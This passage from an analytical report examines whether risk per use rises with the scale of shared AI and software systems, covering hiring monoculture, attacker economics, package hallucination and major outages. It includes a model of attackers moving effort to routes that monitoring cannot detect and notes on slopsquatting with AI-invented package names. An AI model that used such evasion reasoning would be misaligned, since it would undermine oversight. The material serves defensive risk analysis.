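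Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent invented applications to 108 large US companies, where the rate of total rejection was about what we would expect if the companies decided independently. The comparison favours those companies because the experiment's designers made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even careful employers deciding independently would reject some of them repeatedly. The pymetrics data do not show which rejections were mistakes, or how the rate of total rejection changed as the vendor gained clients.

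For current language models, the evidence comes from simulated hiring. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models from different developers, all released in 2025 or later, to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model had favoured one applicant in a pair at random, about 1 per cent of applicants would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6 per cent, and the same models excluded 17.3 per cent after the developers had trained them as assistants.

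Much of this agreement may be justified. Bone and colleagues found that the trained models gave more weight to qualifications, and some excluded applicants were probably weaker than the rival they were compared with. All ten models also compared an applicant with the same rival, while real employers see different pools. But qualifications can't explain why the trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older versions of profiles and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones, because the versions differed only in names and graduation dates. Like Kim and colleagues' hiring test, these results suggest that having employers buy from different developers only partly protects applicants.

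The evidence on lending is less direct. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) used small, older language models as borrowers, not lenders. Each could borrow more, repay or do nothing. In 12 markets, all 15 borrowers saw these options in the same order, and in 12 matched markets the order varied between borrowers. Average debt growth was almost the same in both sets of markets, but debt growth varied about twice as much from market to market when borrowers saw the same order.

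Shared markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58 per cent more debt than those that listed repayment first. In a simulated price fall, they lost about four times as much, because loans go bad only once debt passes a threshold. A shared quirk can therefore raise expected losses without changing average debt, if it adds more to losses in high-debt markets than it removes in low-debt ones.

### The number of jobs limits total harm

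The five-employer example assumes that every good applicant who passes a screening test gets an offer, but employers have a limited number of jobs. Suppose the five employers have 80 jobs between them and there are 100 good applicants. With one shared system, 80 applicants pass and get the jobs. With independent systems, almost all 100 pass at least one test, but there are still only 80 jobs. Twenty good applicants go without a job in both cases, and sharing a system changes only which twenty.

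*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and applicants. Every firm wants the most able applicants but sees only a score, which is the applicant's ability plus a random error. Either all firms share one score for each applicant, or each firm produces its own. Each firm sets the minimum score that just fills its jobs, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

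When all firms use the same score, an applicant who clears one firm's bar clears them all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. When firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs only one score above the bar, and because each applicant has many chances, firms have to set the bar higher. If there are many firms and their scoring errors follow a bell curve, an applicant's best score is a reliable guide to ability, and almost all the jobs go to the most able. Firms therefore hire better people with independent scores. With a shared score, successful applicants are happier on average, but some able applicants miss out on a job they would almost certainly have got under independent scoring.

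When firms share a system, applicants also gain less from sending many applications, because an extra application brings another chance of a lucky score only if firms score independently. Peng and Garg report that, in US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications through a common system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

The limit on total harm holds only if employers fill the jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms with the same ranking may pursue the same candidates and waste interviews, and that information about competition for each candidate helps both firms and candidates. The limit is also weaker where places are not scarce. A bank can usually lend to another creditworthy customer without refusing someone else, so if every bank shares a faulty credit score, more people may go without loans. The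 same applies to a voice system that locks callers out of their accounts. In such cases, the harm per error can rise with market share, much as in the five-employer example.

### Is consistency fairer than chance?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She favours some randomness in each firm's screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that candidates do not all have an equal claim to a job, so fairness need not require giving each one a chance.

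They add that consistency can be fairer even if people deserve chances in proportion to merit. Suppose two candidates deserve chances of 90 and 10 per cent. Always choosing the stronger candidate comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin does. The reply is persuasive when the shared system ranks people roughly correctly. It is less persuasive for the good applicants in the five-employer example, because the system rejects them by mistake and an independent employer might correct that mistake.

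When decision-makers share one algorithm, a whole group can become more or less likely to be shut out, depending on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, but not always the same one, sharing a single algorithm is sure to exclude a group, while using a mix may not. If no algorithm ranks a whole group last, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, though a mix still could by chance. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality can grow if employers' rankings agree more closely for one group than for another.

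Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that bias is easier to find and correct in one system than in many. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Access to one vendor let researchers run the same people through hundreds of models, which would be impossible with hundreds of separate employers. But the vendor's pooled figures had shown no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found such a difference against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data.

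The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. If the first few graduates hired from a little-known college happen to do badly, a shared system may stop recommending the college's graduates to anyone, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. With separate systems, some firms would probably have had better luck and kept hiring them. In simulations of repeated choices between two options, groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often than one group with shared records. A shared system could deliberately try uncertain candidates, but each employer would rather have the candidate who looks best today.

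### Training models that make different mistakes

Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared system can combine many opinions. In their simulations, a shared average of all the firms' scores selected better candidates than the firms did separately. But an average still gives every firm the same answer, so a candidate it wrongly rejects has no other firm to turn to. Those candidates need firms to use several accurate models that make different mistakes.

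*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train such models from a limited supply of data. It considers k models that make yes-or-no decisions, and measures the chance that all k are wrong about the same person. The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained on a random sample misjudges a given person with probability q, all k do so with probability q^k. For five models and q = 0.2, that probability is 0.032 per cent, as in the first row of the five-employer table. However, training five models this way takes five times as much data as training one.

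Developers can't avoid needing some of this extra data. Suppose a small group of qualified people makes up a share p of the population, and a model can recognise them only after seeing an example. There is a probability of about e^(−t) that a sample of t/p people includes nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject them, however many models there are. To bring that probability below a target γ, t must be at least ln(1/γ), which is about 7 for one in a thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at this rate whichever training method the developers use, provided that the number of models is not too large.

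More models can help if the errors come from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Developers can then train several models on the same data with different random choices. Cohen and colleagues give a guarantee for methods whose answers depend very little on the sample. If the random choices are fixed, such a method gives the same answer about a person when trained on two different samples, except with a small probability ρ. If q is below one half, then for all but a share √ρ of possible samples, the chance that all k models misjudge the person is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this bound is again 0.032 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples.

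Training methods this stable need a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples for a few models, unless stability is needed for another reason. They prove their theorems for yes-or-no decisions with a definite right answer and leave rankings, which many employers use, to future work.

Separate data may not be enough to prevent shared errors if all the products start from the same foundation model. Suppose a foundation model has a 10 per cent chance of a blind spot that makes every product built on it reject a given good applicant. Without the blind spot, each product wrongly rejects the applicant about 11 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so each product's overall error rate is 20 per cent. If five employers use products built on five independently trained foundation models, all five reject the applicant 0.032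 per cent of the time. If the products share one foundation model, all five reject the applicant about 10 per cent of the time, even if each company adapted the model with its own data.

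## Does wide use attract attackers, or improve defence?

The calculations for spreading attacks took as given how often an attacker compromises a first agent. Attackers choose their targets, though, and a system with more users may be worth more to them, but its developer also hears about faults sooner and can afford more security. Whether risk per use rises or falls with scale depends on which of these effects is stronger.

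### When an attack pays

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's value to a criminal as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and preparing the attack. Much of that cost is the same however many people use the target.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, succeeds against 0.5 per cent of users and earns $100 from each victim. The attacker earns an average of 50 cents per user, so the attack is profitable only if the system has more than 2 million users. If victims lose what the attacker gains, the risk per user from this attack is zero below that point and 50 cents above it. The new user who makes the attack profitable adds about $1 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to other people.

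With many attackers, the number of attacks rises gradually as the income from an attack grows, instead of in a single step. Suppose there are ten attackers, with costs of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. Each attacks if the income at least covers their cost, and their attacks don't interfere with each other.

| Users | Active attackers | Loss per user | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
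| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 million | 1 | $0.50 | $1 million |
| 5 million | 2 | $1.00 | $5 million |
| 10 million | 5 | $2.50 | $25 million |
| 20 million | 10 | $5.00 | $100 million |
| 40 million | 10 | $5.00 | $200 million |

As the number of users grows tenfold, from 2 million to 20 million, total loss grows a hundredfold, a scale elasticity of 2 with respect to users. Above 20 million, all ten attackers are active and the elasticity is 1. A pilot with a million users would not have shown any of these losses.

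The example leaves out defence. Suppose the developer spent more on security for each extra user, and this raised the first attacker's cost by 40 cents per user. The attacker's net gain would fall to 10 cents per user, and the attack would break even at 10 million users instead of 2 million. If the cost rose by 60 cents per user, the attack would never pay. Risk per use therefore rises only if the attacker's potential gain grows faster than the cost of the attack. Carlini and colleagues think it usually does, because a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. This would explain why criminals have mostly left little-used software alone.

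AI may remove that protection. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can cheaply find simple flaws in obscure programs, and can extort more from each victim by tailoring the demands. If the cost in the example fell to $10,000, the threshold would drop to 20,000 users. Small systems would become more dangerous, and the risk from that attack would no longer depend on scale for systems above the new threshold.

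Carlini and colleagues did not expect the models of early 2025 to break into the best-protected systems, but that has changed. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of candidate flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The cost of attacks is thus falling for popular targets too, and the effect on the slope depends on where it falls most.

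### An attacker who responds to fleet size

In Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model, a shared failure with a fixed probability gives the same floor on expected shortfall for any number of agents. The result changes when an attacker decides how hard to try.

The attacker can strike the shared model and do M units of harm to each of n agents, or strike one separate system and do v units in all. Each unit of harm is worth w to the attacker. Striking the shared model costs C more, because it is better protected and the authorities will pursue the attacker harder. The shared model is the better target when wMn − C exceeds wv, which means

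n > v/M + C/(wM).

Suppose M and v are both 1 and C is 30. An attacker with w = 1, like a thief who wants money and fears the police, switches to the shared model at 31 agents. An attacker with w = 10, like a hostile state that wants disruption, switches at 4.

An attacker who has settled on the shared model then chooses p, the probability of a successful attack on the whole fleet. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the effort costs κp²/2, so the attacker maximises wMn·p − κp²/2. The best choice is p = wMn/κ, up to a limit of 1, so doubling the fleet doubles the probability of a successful attack until it reaches that limit. Their illustrative values (wM = 1, κ = 2,000, M = 1 and 0.15 units of other harm per agent) give the following results.

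| Agents | Probability of attack | Mean harm per agent | Expected-shortfall floor, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 3% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Here scale raises mean harm as well as harm in the tail. The floor stops rising at 100 agents, because by then attacks make up all of the worst five per cent of outcomes. Mean harm keeps rising until there are 2,000 agents, so someone who measured only the tail would conclude much too early that scale had stopped mattering.

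The result requires the attacker's prize to grow in proportion to the fleet size, n, and the attacker's cost, κ, not to depend on n. Either condition can fail. The prize can stop growing because a company can only pay so much ransom, however many agents it runs. If security spending makes κ grow in proportion to n, the probability of attack stays constant and so does the floor. If κ grows faster than n, larger fleets are safer. Nagaraj and Lee say the attacker's aims, costs and abilities are the least known part of the model.

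Nagaraj and Lee also answer the objection that most criminals prefer easy targets. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a disruptive attacker breaks the shared model and does 10 units of harm, and that ordinary crime always does less. The average harm over the worst 4 per cent of outcomes is then 10, whatever ordinary criminals do. They conclude that past incidents, which come mostly from ordinary criminals, are a poor guide to the worst case. That is a fair warning, but the 4 per cent is an assumption, and the absence of such attacks so far can't confirm or refute it.

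### Defence against an attacker who adapts

Nagaraj and Lee are sceptical about monitoring. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that monitoring can detect and one that it can't. As spending on detection rises, the share of effort that goes into the undetectable route increases from 14 per cent to nearly all, and the harm done through that route increases from 0.15 to 0.40.

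The same numbers can support a more favourable view of detection, because total harm through both routes falls from 1.08 to 0.40. The shift makes the outcome worse overall only if a unit of hidden harm is nearly four times as bad as a unit of the other kind, which is possible if hidden harm is irreversible. An attacker whose returns fall by that much might also give up, but the calculation excludes this by assuming a fixed amount of effort.

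They are more hopeful about removing dangerous abilities, for example by giving a payment agent a limit it cannot exceed. This makes an attack less harmful and less worth attempting. However, each firm pays for its own precautions while others share the benefit. In a simulated network of 200 firms, where a break-in at one could spread to others, each firm chose its level of protection without counting the marginal risk to the others. Requiring the level that was best for the whole network cut expected harm by 39 per cent.

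### The argument over Windows

Security experts had this dispute about ordinary software long before they had it about AI. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned against society's dependence on Microsoft's operating system. They wrote that the company's "near-monopoly status itself magnifies security risk" and called for an end to the monoculture (quoted in Windley, 2003, *The Cost of Principle*).

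One attack can hit every copy of Windows. As with any shared failure, though, the risk per use rises only if popularity also attracts more attacks or makes each one more damaging.

Some critics agreed that popularity attracts attacks but rejected diversity as the remedy. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg said that virus writers go after any popular system. He said Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share, and that alternatives to Windows would also become targets if they grew.

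Whether splitting a market helps depends on the attackers' costs. Suppose 10 million users of one system are split evenly between two. If the only attack costs $1 million per system, both systems still exceed the 2 million users that make it worthwhile, so nobody is safer. With the ten attackers in the table instead, only two would find a system of 5 million users worth attacking, so the loss per user falls from $2.50 to $1.00. Gartenberg's reply is strongest where attacks are cheap. The Macintosh example is weak evidence in either direction, because Apple's software, the internet and virus writers' methods all changed at the same time as its market share.

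Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, points out that diversity can also help attackers, because an organisation with several systems has more places where they can get in. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) discusses a cheaper proposal, to vary the copies of one popular product so that a given worm could infect only some of them. The article nevertheless calls the case for diversity seductive but unsound.

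Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, still called monoculture dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but by then he thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems already in use than in diversity. Securosis, commenting on the renewed debate, remarked that Microsoft had greatly improved its security by that time. A dominant company can afford such improvements, and public criticism gives it a reason to make them. Free components that many companies build into their products may have no owner with that money or incentive. By 2014, according to a post on Slashdot, Geer's concern had moved from Windows to shared code such as OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained the Heartbleed flaw.

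### Package names that models invent

Coding models allow a more direct test of whether attackers target widely used systems. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for people to install it.

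Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The same 104 made-up names appeared in answers from all five models. An attacker who registered a package under one of those names could reach users of every model, so n for this attack is the combined use of all five.

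A malicious package published under a name invented by AI could reach many people. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test in which a researcher published a harmless package under an invented name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated tools also download packages. Use of coding agents is also growing quickly. In the projects examined by *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the share of code changes credited to AI, excluding simple bots, rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for half of the AI changes.

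Attackers have so far shown little interest. Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov found, or 1.1 per cent. At least one of these packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. Only one of the 104 names common to all five models was registered, and that package was empty. Those names had the widest reach, and Churilov had accidentally published the list, so one would expect more registrations if wide use attracts attackers.

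The test was weak. Churilov found that none of the 87 common names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 names that exactly four models had invented. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1 per cent only if the rate reached about 10.5 per cent. Many of the common names were also unavailable. PyPI, the main registry for Python, said that its rules left only 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list open to outsiders. Successful defence may therefore explain part of the apparent lack of interest. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

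Models may also repeat the same weaknesses in the code they write. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems used a narrower range of algorithms than human solutions did. They suggest that this could leave many companies with the same vulnerability, which would let an attacker who finds it use it against more victims. But they did not measure vulnerabilities, and they also found that models favour correct and efficient solutions.

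### How more users can make each use safer

A developer with many users finds rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes one failure in ten million uses, users report every failure, and the developer needs ten reports to find the cause and then 30 days to fix it.

| Uses a day | Tenth report | Failures in the first year | Failures per billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | after 27 years | 0.4 | 100 |
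| 10 million | day 10 | 40 | 11 |
| 1 billion | first day | 3,010 | 8 |

Risk per use falls by a factor of nine between the smallest service and the middle one. It barely changes with more users after that, because the 30 days of repair account for most of the failures. A quicker repair would reduce it further.

Reporting matters just as much. If users reported only one failure in a hundred, the middle service would need 1,000 failures to get ten reports, and would not find the fault in its first year. Reports must also reach someone who can act on them. A bank may hear that its help desk gave a customer bad advice and never tell the company that developed the model. The calculation also assumes that the harm is small enough to accept a few dozen failures in order to find the fault.

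When a developer fixes a flaw centrally, the fix reaches every user at once. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested seven ways to stop models from inventing Python packages. The best, which lets a model look up relevant information before it answers, cut the rate from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent, averaged over eight models. Three of the seven made the problem worse, in one case raising the rate to 32.3 per cent. If a developer had applied that one to a popular product, it would have made the problem worse for all users at once.

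More money is also spent on finding flaws in popular software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 bugs in version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them rated high in severity, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. The cost of such a search per Firefox user is tiny. But the paper notes that money for defence has been concentrated in well-funded companies. Wide use alone also did not ensure that people found every flaw, since Mythos uncovered old bugs in FFmpeg, free video software that many other programs contain.

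A count of repaired bugs doesn't show that users suffered fewer attacks, because an attacker who loses one way in can look for another. Repairing a fault prevents the accidents it would have caused, so wide use is more likely to lower the risk per use from accidents than from deliberate attacks.

### Scale or the passage of time?

Fatal accidents per flight on commercial airlines have fallen over several decades as the number of flights has grown. Airlines and manufacturers investigate accidents and share the lessons, so more flying plausibly made each flight safer. But engines, navigation, training and regulation also improved, and some of that would have happened with fewer flights.

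Steady growth makes the two explanations impossible to separate. Suppose risk per use, r, falls with both scale and time:

ln r = a − b·ln n − c·t,

where t is the year, b measures the effect of scale and c the effect of time. If use grows at a constant rate g, then ln n rises by g each year and ln r falls by bg + c. The data reveal only that sum.

If use grows by 10 per cent a year and risk per use falls by 5 per cent a year, scale alone would explain the fall in risk with a b of 0.54, which makes the elasticity of total harm 0.46. Time alone would explain it equally well, with an elasticity of 1. For an AI product whose use grows tenfold in a year, total harm would rise by a factor of 2.9 if scale was the cause, or 9.5 if time was.

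Researchers could better isolate the effect of scale by comparing systems of the same age that differ in how many are in use, such as two aircraft models introduced in the same year. Even then, airlines may buy more of the model that has proved safer, so safety would be causing scale. A driverless-taxi company could provide a cleaner test by adding cars in one city while leaving its software and routes unchanged. If it changes all three together, researchers can learn little about the effect of fleet size from a falling crash rate.

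In a repeated test, the best coding models invented software packages about as often in 2026 as in 2024, despite two more years of development and much wider use. The best model in the 2024 study invented 3.59 per cent of the packages it mentioned. When Churilov repeated the study with 2026 models, the best invented 3.63 per cent, even though his corrected method is more lenient because it no longer counts some correct code as an error. An earlier method, closer to the original but with outdated package lists, put the 2026 models at 4.6 to 6.1 per cent. Openly available models did improve, from an average of 21.7 per cent in 2024 to 4.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, but that compares a mixed group of older models with one leading model.

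## Does dependence on a widely used system make its failures worse?

The harm from a failure depends partly on the fallback, meaning the people, skills or other systems that can take over. A bookkeeper who has let a program reconcile the accounts for ten years may no longer be able to do it by hand, so an outage disrupts her work more than it would have in her first week with the program. But that would be true even if nobody else used it. Reliance makes the risk per use rise with scale only if the fallback that users share shrinks as more people adopt the system.

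### Heavy reliance and wide reliance

Suppose the bookkeeper works in an office of ten. If the other nine still know how to do the accounts by hand, one of them can cover for her during the outage. If all ten have lost the skill, nobody can, so the outage does more damage even though she is no more out of practice than before.

Rival suppliers can run short of capacity in a similar way. Suppose a leading AI service goes down and its rivals can handle 25 per cent more than their normal load. The table shows what happens to every 100 uses in the market.

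| Leader's market share | Uses that need a new supplier | Rivals' spare capacity | Share of those uses left unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 30% | 30 | 17.5 | 42% |
| 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 75% |
| 80% | 80 | 5 | 94% |

As the leading system's market share grows, its failure leaves more customers needing service and less rival capacity to provide it. If the leader's share is s and rivals can take on 25 per cent more than their current load, the unserved part of the market is s − 0.25(1 − s) once s exceeds 20 per cent. At a share of 50 per cent, the scale elasticity with respect to market share is about 1.7, meaning that a 1 per cent relative increase in s raises the unserved part by about 1.7 per cent. The example assumes that customers can switch within hours and that the rivals' systems keep working.

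A shared pool of skill shrinks more slowly. If a profession stops teaching newcomers to work unaided and 5 per cent of its skilled staff leave each year, 60 per cent remain after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty. An outage soon after everyone has adopted a system could therefore do much less damage than the same outage twenty years later, even if the number of users hasn't changed. The number of users and how heavily they rely on the system also tend to grow together, so if outages became more damaging over the years, that alone would not be enough to tell which was responsible.

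### Airlines after the CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its program on customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the program expected 20 input fields and received 21, which made it read beyond the end of its data and crash the computer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to companies that run critical services. Ten days after the update, the number of computers online was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

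The insurance firm Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It put the number of companies hit at 125, with an average loss of $44 million. Industry averages ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Much of that gap probably reflects how heavily each industry relied on the affected computers, not how many other companies were down.

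Delta Air Lines had by far the slowest recovery of the large US carriers from the CrowdStrike outage. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal four days after most competitors. Its chief executive said the outage cost the airline $500 million in five days and that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024).

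Each cancellation also made the others harder to recover from. Koenig (2024), in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, reports that one of Delta's crew-tracking tools could not process so many changes at once. Delta's flights were also more than 90 per cent full that weekend, so there were few seats for stranded passengers. An airline can usually handle a single cancellation by finding another crew and spreading the passengers over later flights, but after thousands of cancellations it runs out of spare crews and seats, so the damage per cancelled flight rises.

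However, Delta's trouble depended on how many of its own flights were cancelled, not on how many customers CrowdStrike had. United received the same update, cancelled nearly 1,500 flights and was almost back to normal by Monday. Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights after a winter storm in December 2022, and its crew-scheduling system also slowed the recovery, even though no widely shared software had failed. Delta might therefore have had much the same trouble if it had been CrowdStrike's only customer.

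Wide use of CrowdStrike probably did some additional harm in the first days, when several other airlines had also grounded flights and could take few of Delta's passengers. Even then, passengers had some alternatives. Koenig notes that Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights. By the fourth day, a Delta passenger stranded in Denver could book a seat on Frontier, which had also been hit but had largely recovered.

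### When recovery itself breaks down

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 gives clearer evidence of crowding. AWS rents computing power to other companies, and a fault in its Virginia data centres deleted the internet address of a database that many of its other services use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers restored the database in less than three hours, but the full disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

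Most of the delay began with the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a temporary lease on each server and has to check in every few minutes to keep it. The checks needed the database, so leases expired while it was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before they were complete and went back into the queue. The system entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse" and stopped making progress.

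The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which restored the leases about three hours after the database came back. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new servers started without working connections. These servers failed automatic health checks, which also took working equipment out of service.

In the earlier example of misdirected invoices, staff could repair a fixed number of errors a day. At AWS, so many servers needed attention at once that the capacity to recover dropped to almost nothing, and customers waited longer as a result. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, though, and customers who did not need new ones could avoid much of the later trouble.

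Some fallbacks failed as well. Many companies run their call centres on Amazon Connect, where callers heard busy tones or silence. A retailer whose website and phone lines depended on AWS could lose both at once. AWS customers also couldn't open support requests for nearly three hours.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites an estimate by the analytics firm CyberCube that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and caused insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Because the top of that range is about fifteen times the bottom, we can't estimate how much of the loss came from crowding. Nine days after the AWS outage began, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud. The controls meant to catch such mistakes had been disabled by a software bug.

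In the next large failure, rival AI services shared a dependency on Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of the world's websites. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November to a database change that doubled the size of a file. The file feeds a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic. The main disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for about 50 more minutes.

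A Cloudflare outage took ChatGPT offline and reportedly caused problems for Claude too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A company that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT may have lost both, although neither AI model had failed. As with backups that run on the same model, such double failures become more likely as Cloudflare's market share grows.

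### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars wait for a reply, which normally comes quickly.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and the car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of them.

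The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not vehicles.

Each car's delay depended on how many others were requesting help. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, which is hard to sort out if remote workers deal with each car separately. The hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes.

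This is the best example of an AI system whose failures got worse because many units needed the same fallback. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) comes close to confirming this cause. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, found that they worked in smaller power cuts, and is now adapting them "to match our current scale". But smaller power cuts also put out fewer traffic lights, so fleet size was not the only difference.

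The size of the effect is unknown. Not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark lights, and the blackout would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has per vehicle. It has since updated the cars to recognise a regional blackout, which should reduce requests. If that works, a larger fleet could cope with the next power cut better than the smaller one did.

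### Outages of AI services in 2026

Chatbot outages have mostly been short. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies on users' complaints, lists 22 ChatGPT incidents totalling about 22.5 hours in the year to 3 September 2026, or roughly 0.26 per cent of the year. A longer disruption on 25 November caused errors for some users for 4 hours and 24 minutes and also affected the online version of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

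Anthropic had a broader but shorter failure on 29 September. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) describes errors in its apps, its coding tool and the API that other companies' products use to access Claude. Most services were back in about an hour. A second fault kept many users from signing in, and some messages from that hour may have been lost.

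Neither company's incident notice gives the number of affected users or the cost. With more than a billion weekly users, even a brief ChatGPT failure can waste a great deal of time, but the proportional model already predicts that. Showing that scale made the damage per user worse would require signs of crowding, such as rival services slowing down as ChatGPT's users arrived. This may have happened on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble. TechCrunch suggested that displaced ChatGPT users might have overloaded the other two, but a common technical fault could also explain the problems.

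### What happens when people lose access

Outages and bans also let researchers measure how much people rely on AI. The best-known case is Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose.

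Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and had different results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban was a weak test of dependence. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost much skill by then, and programmers could easily evade the block or use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot.

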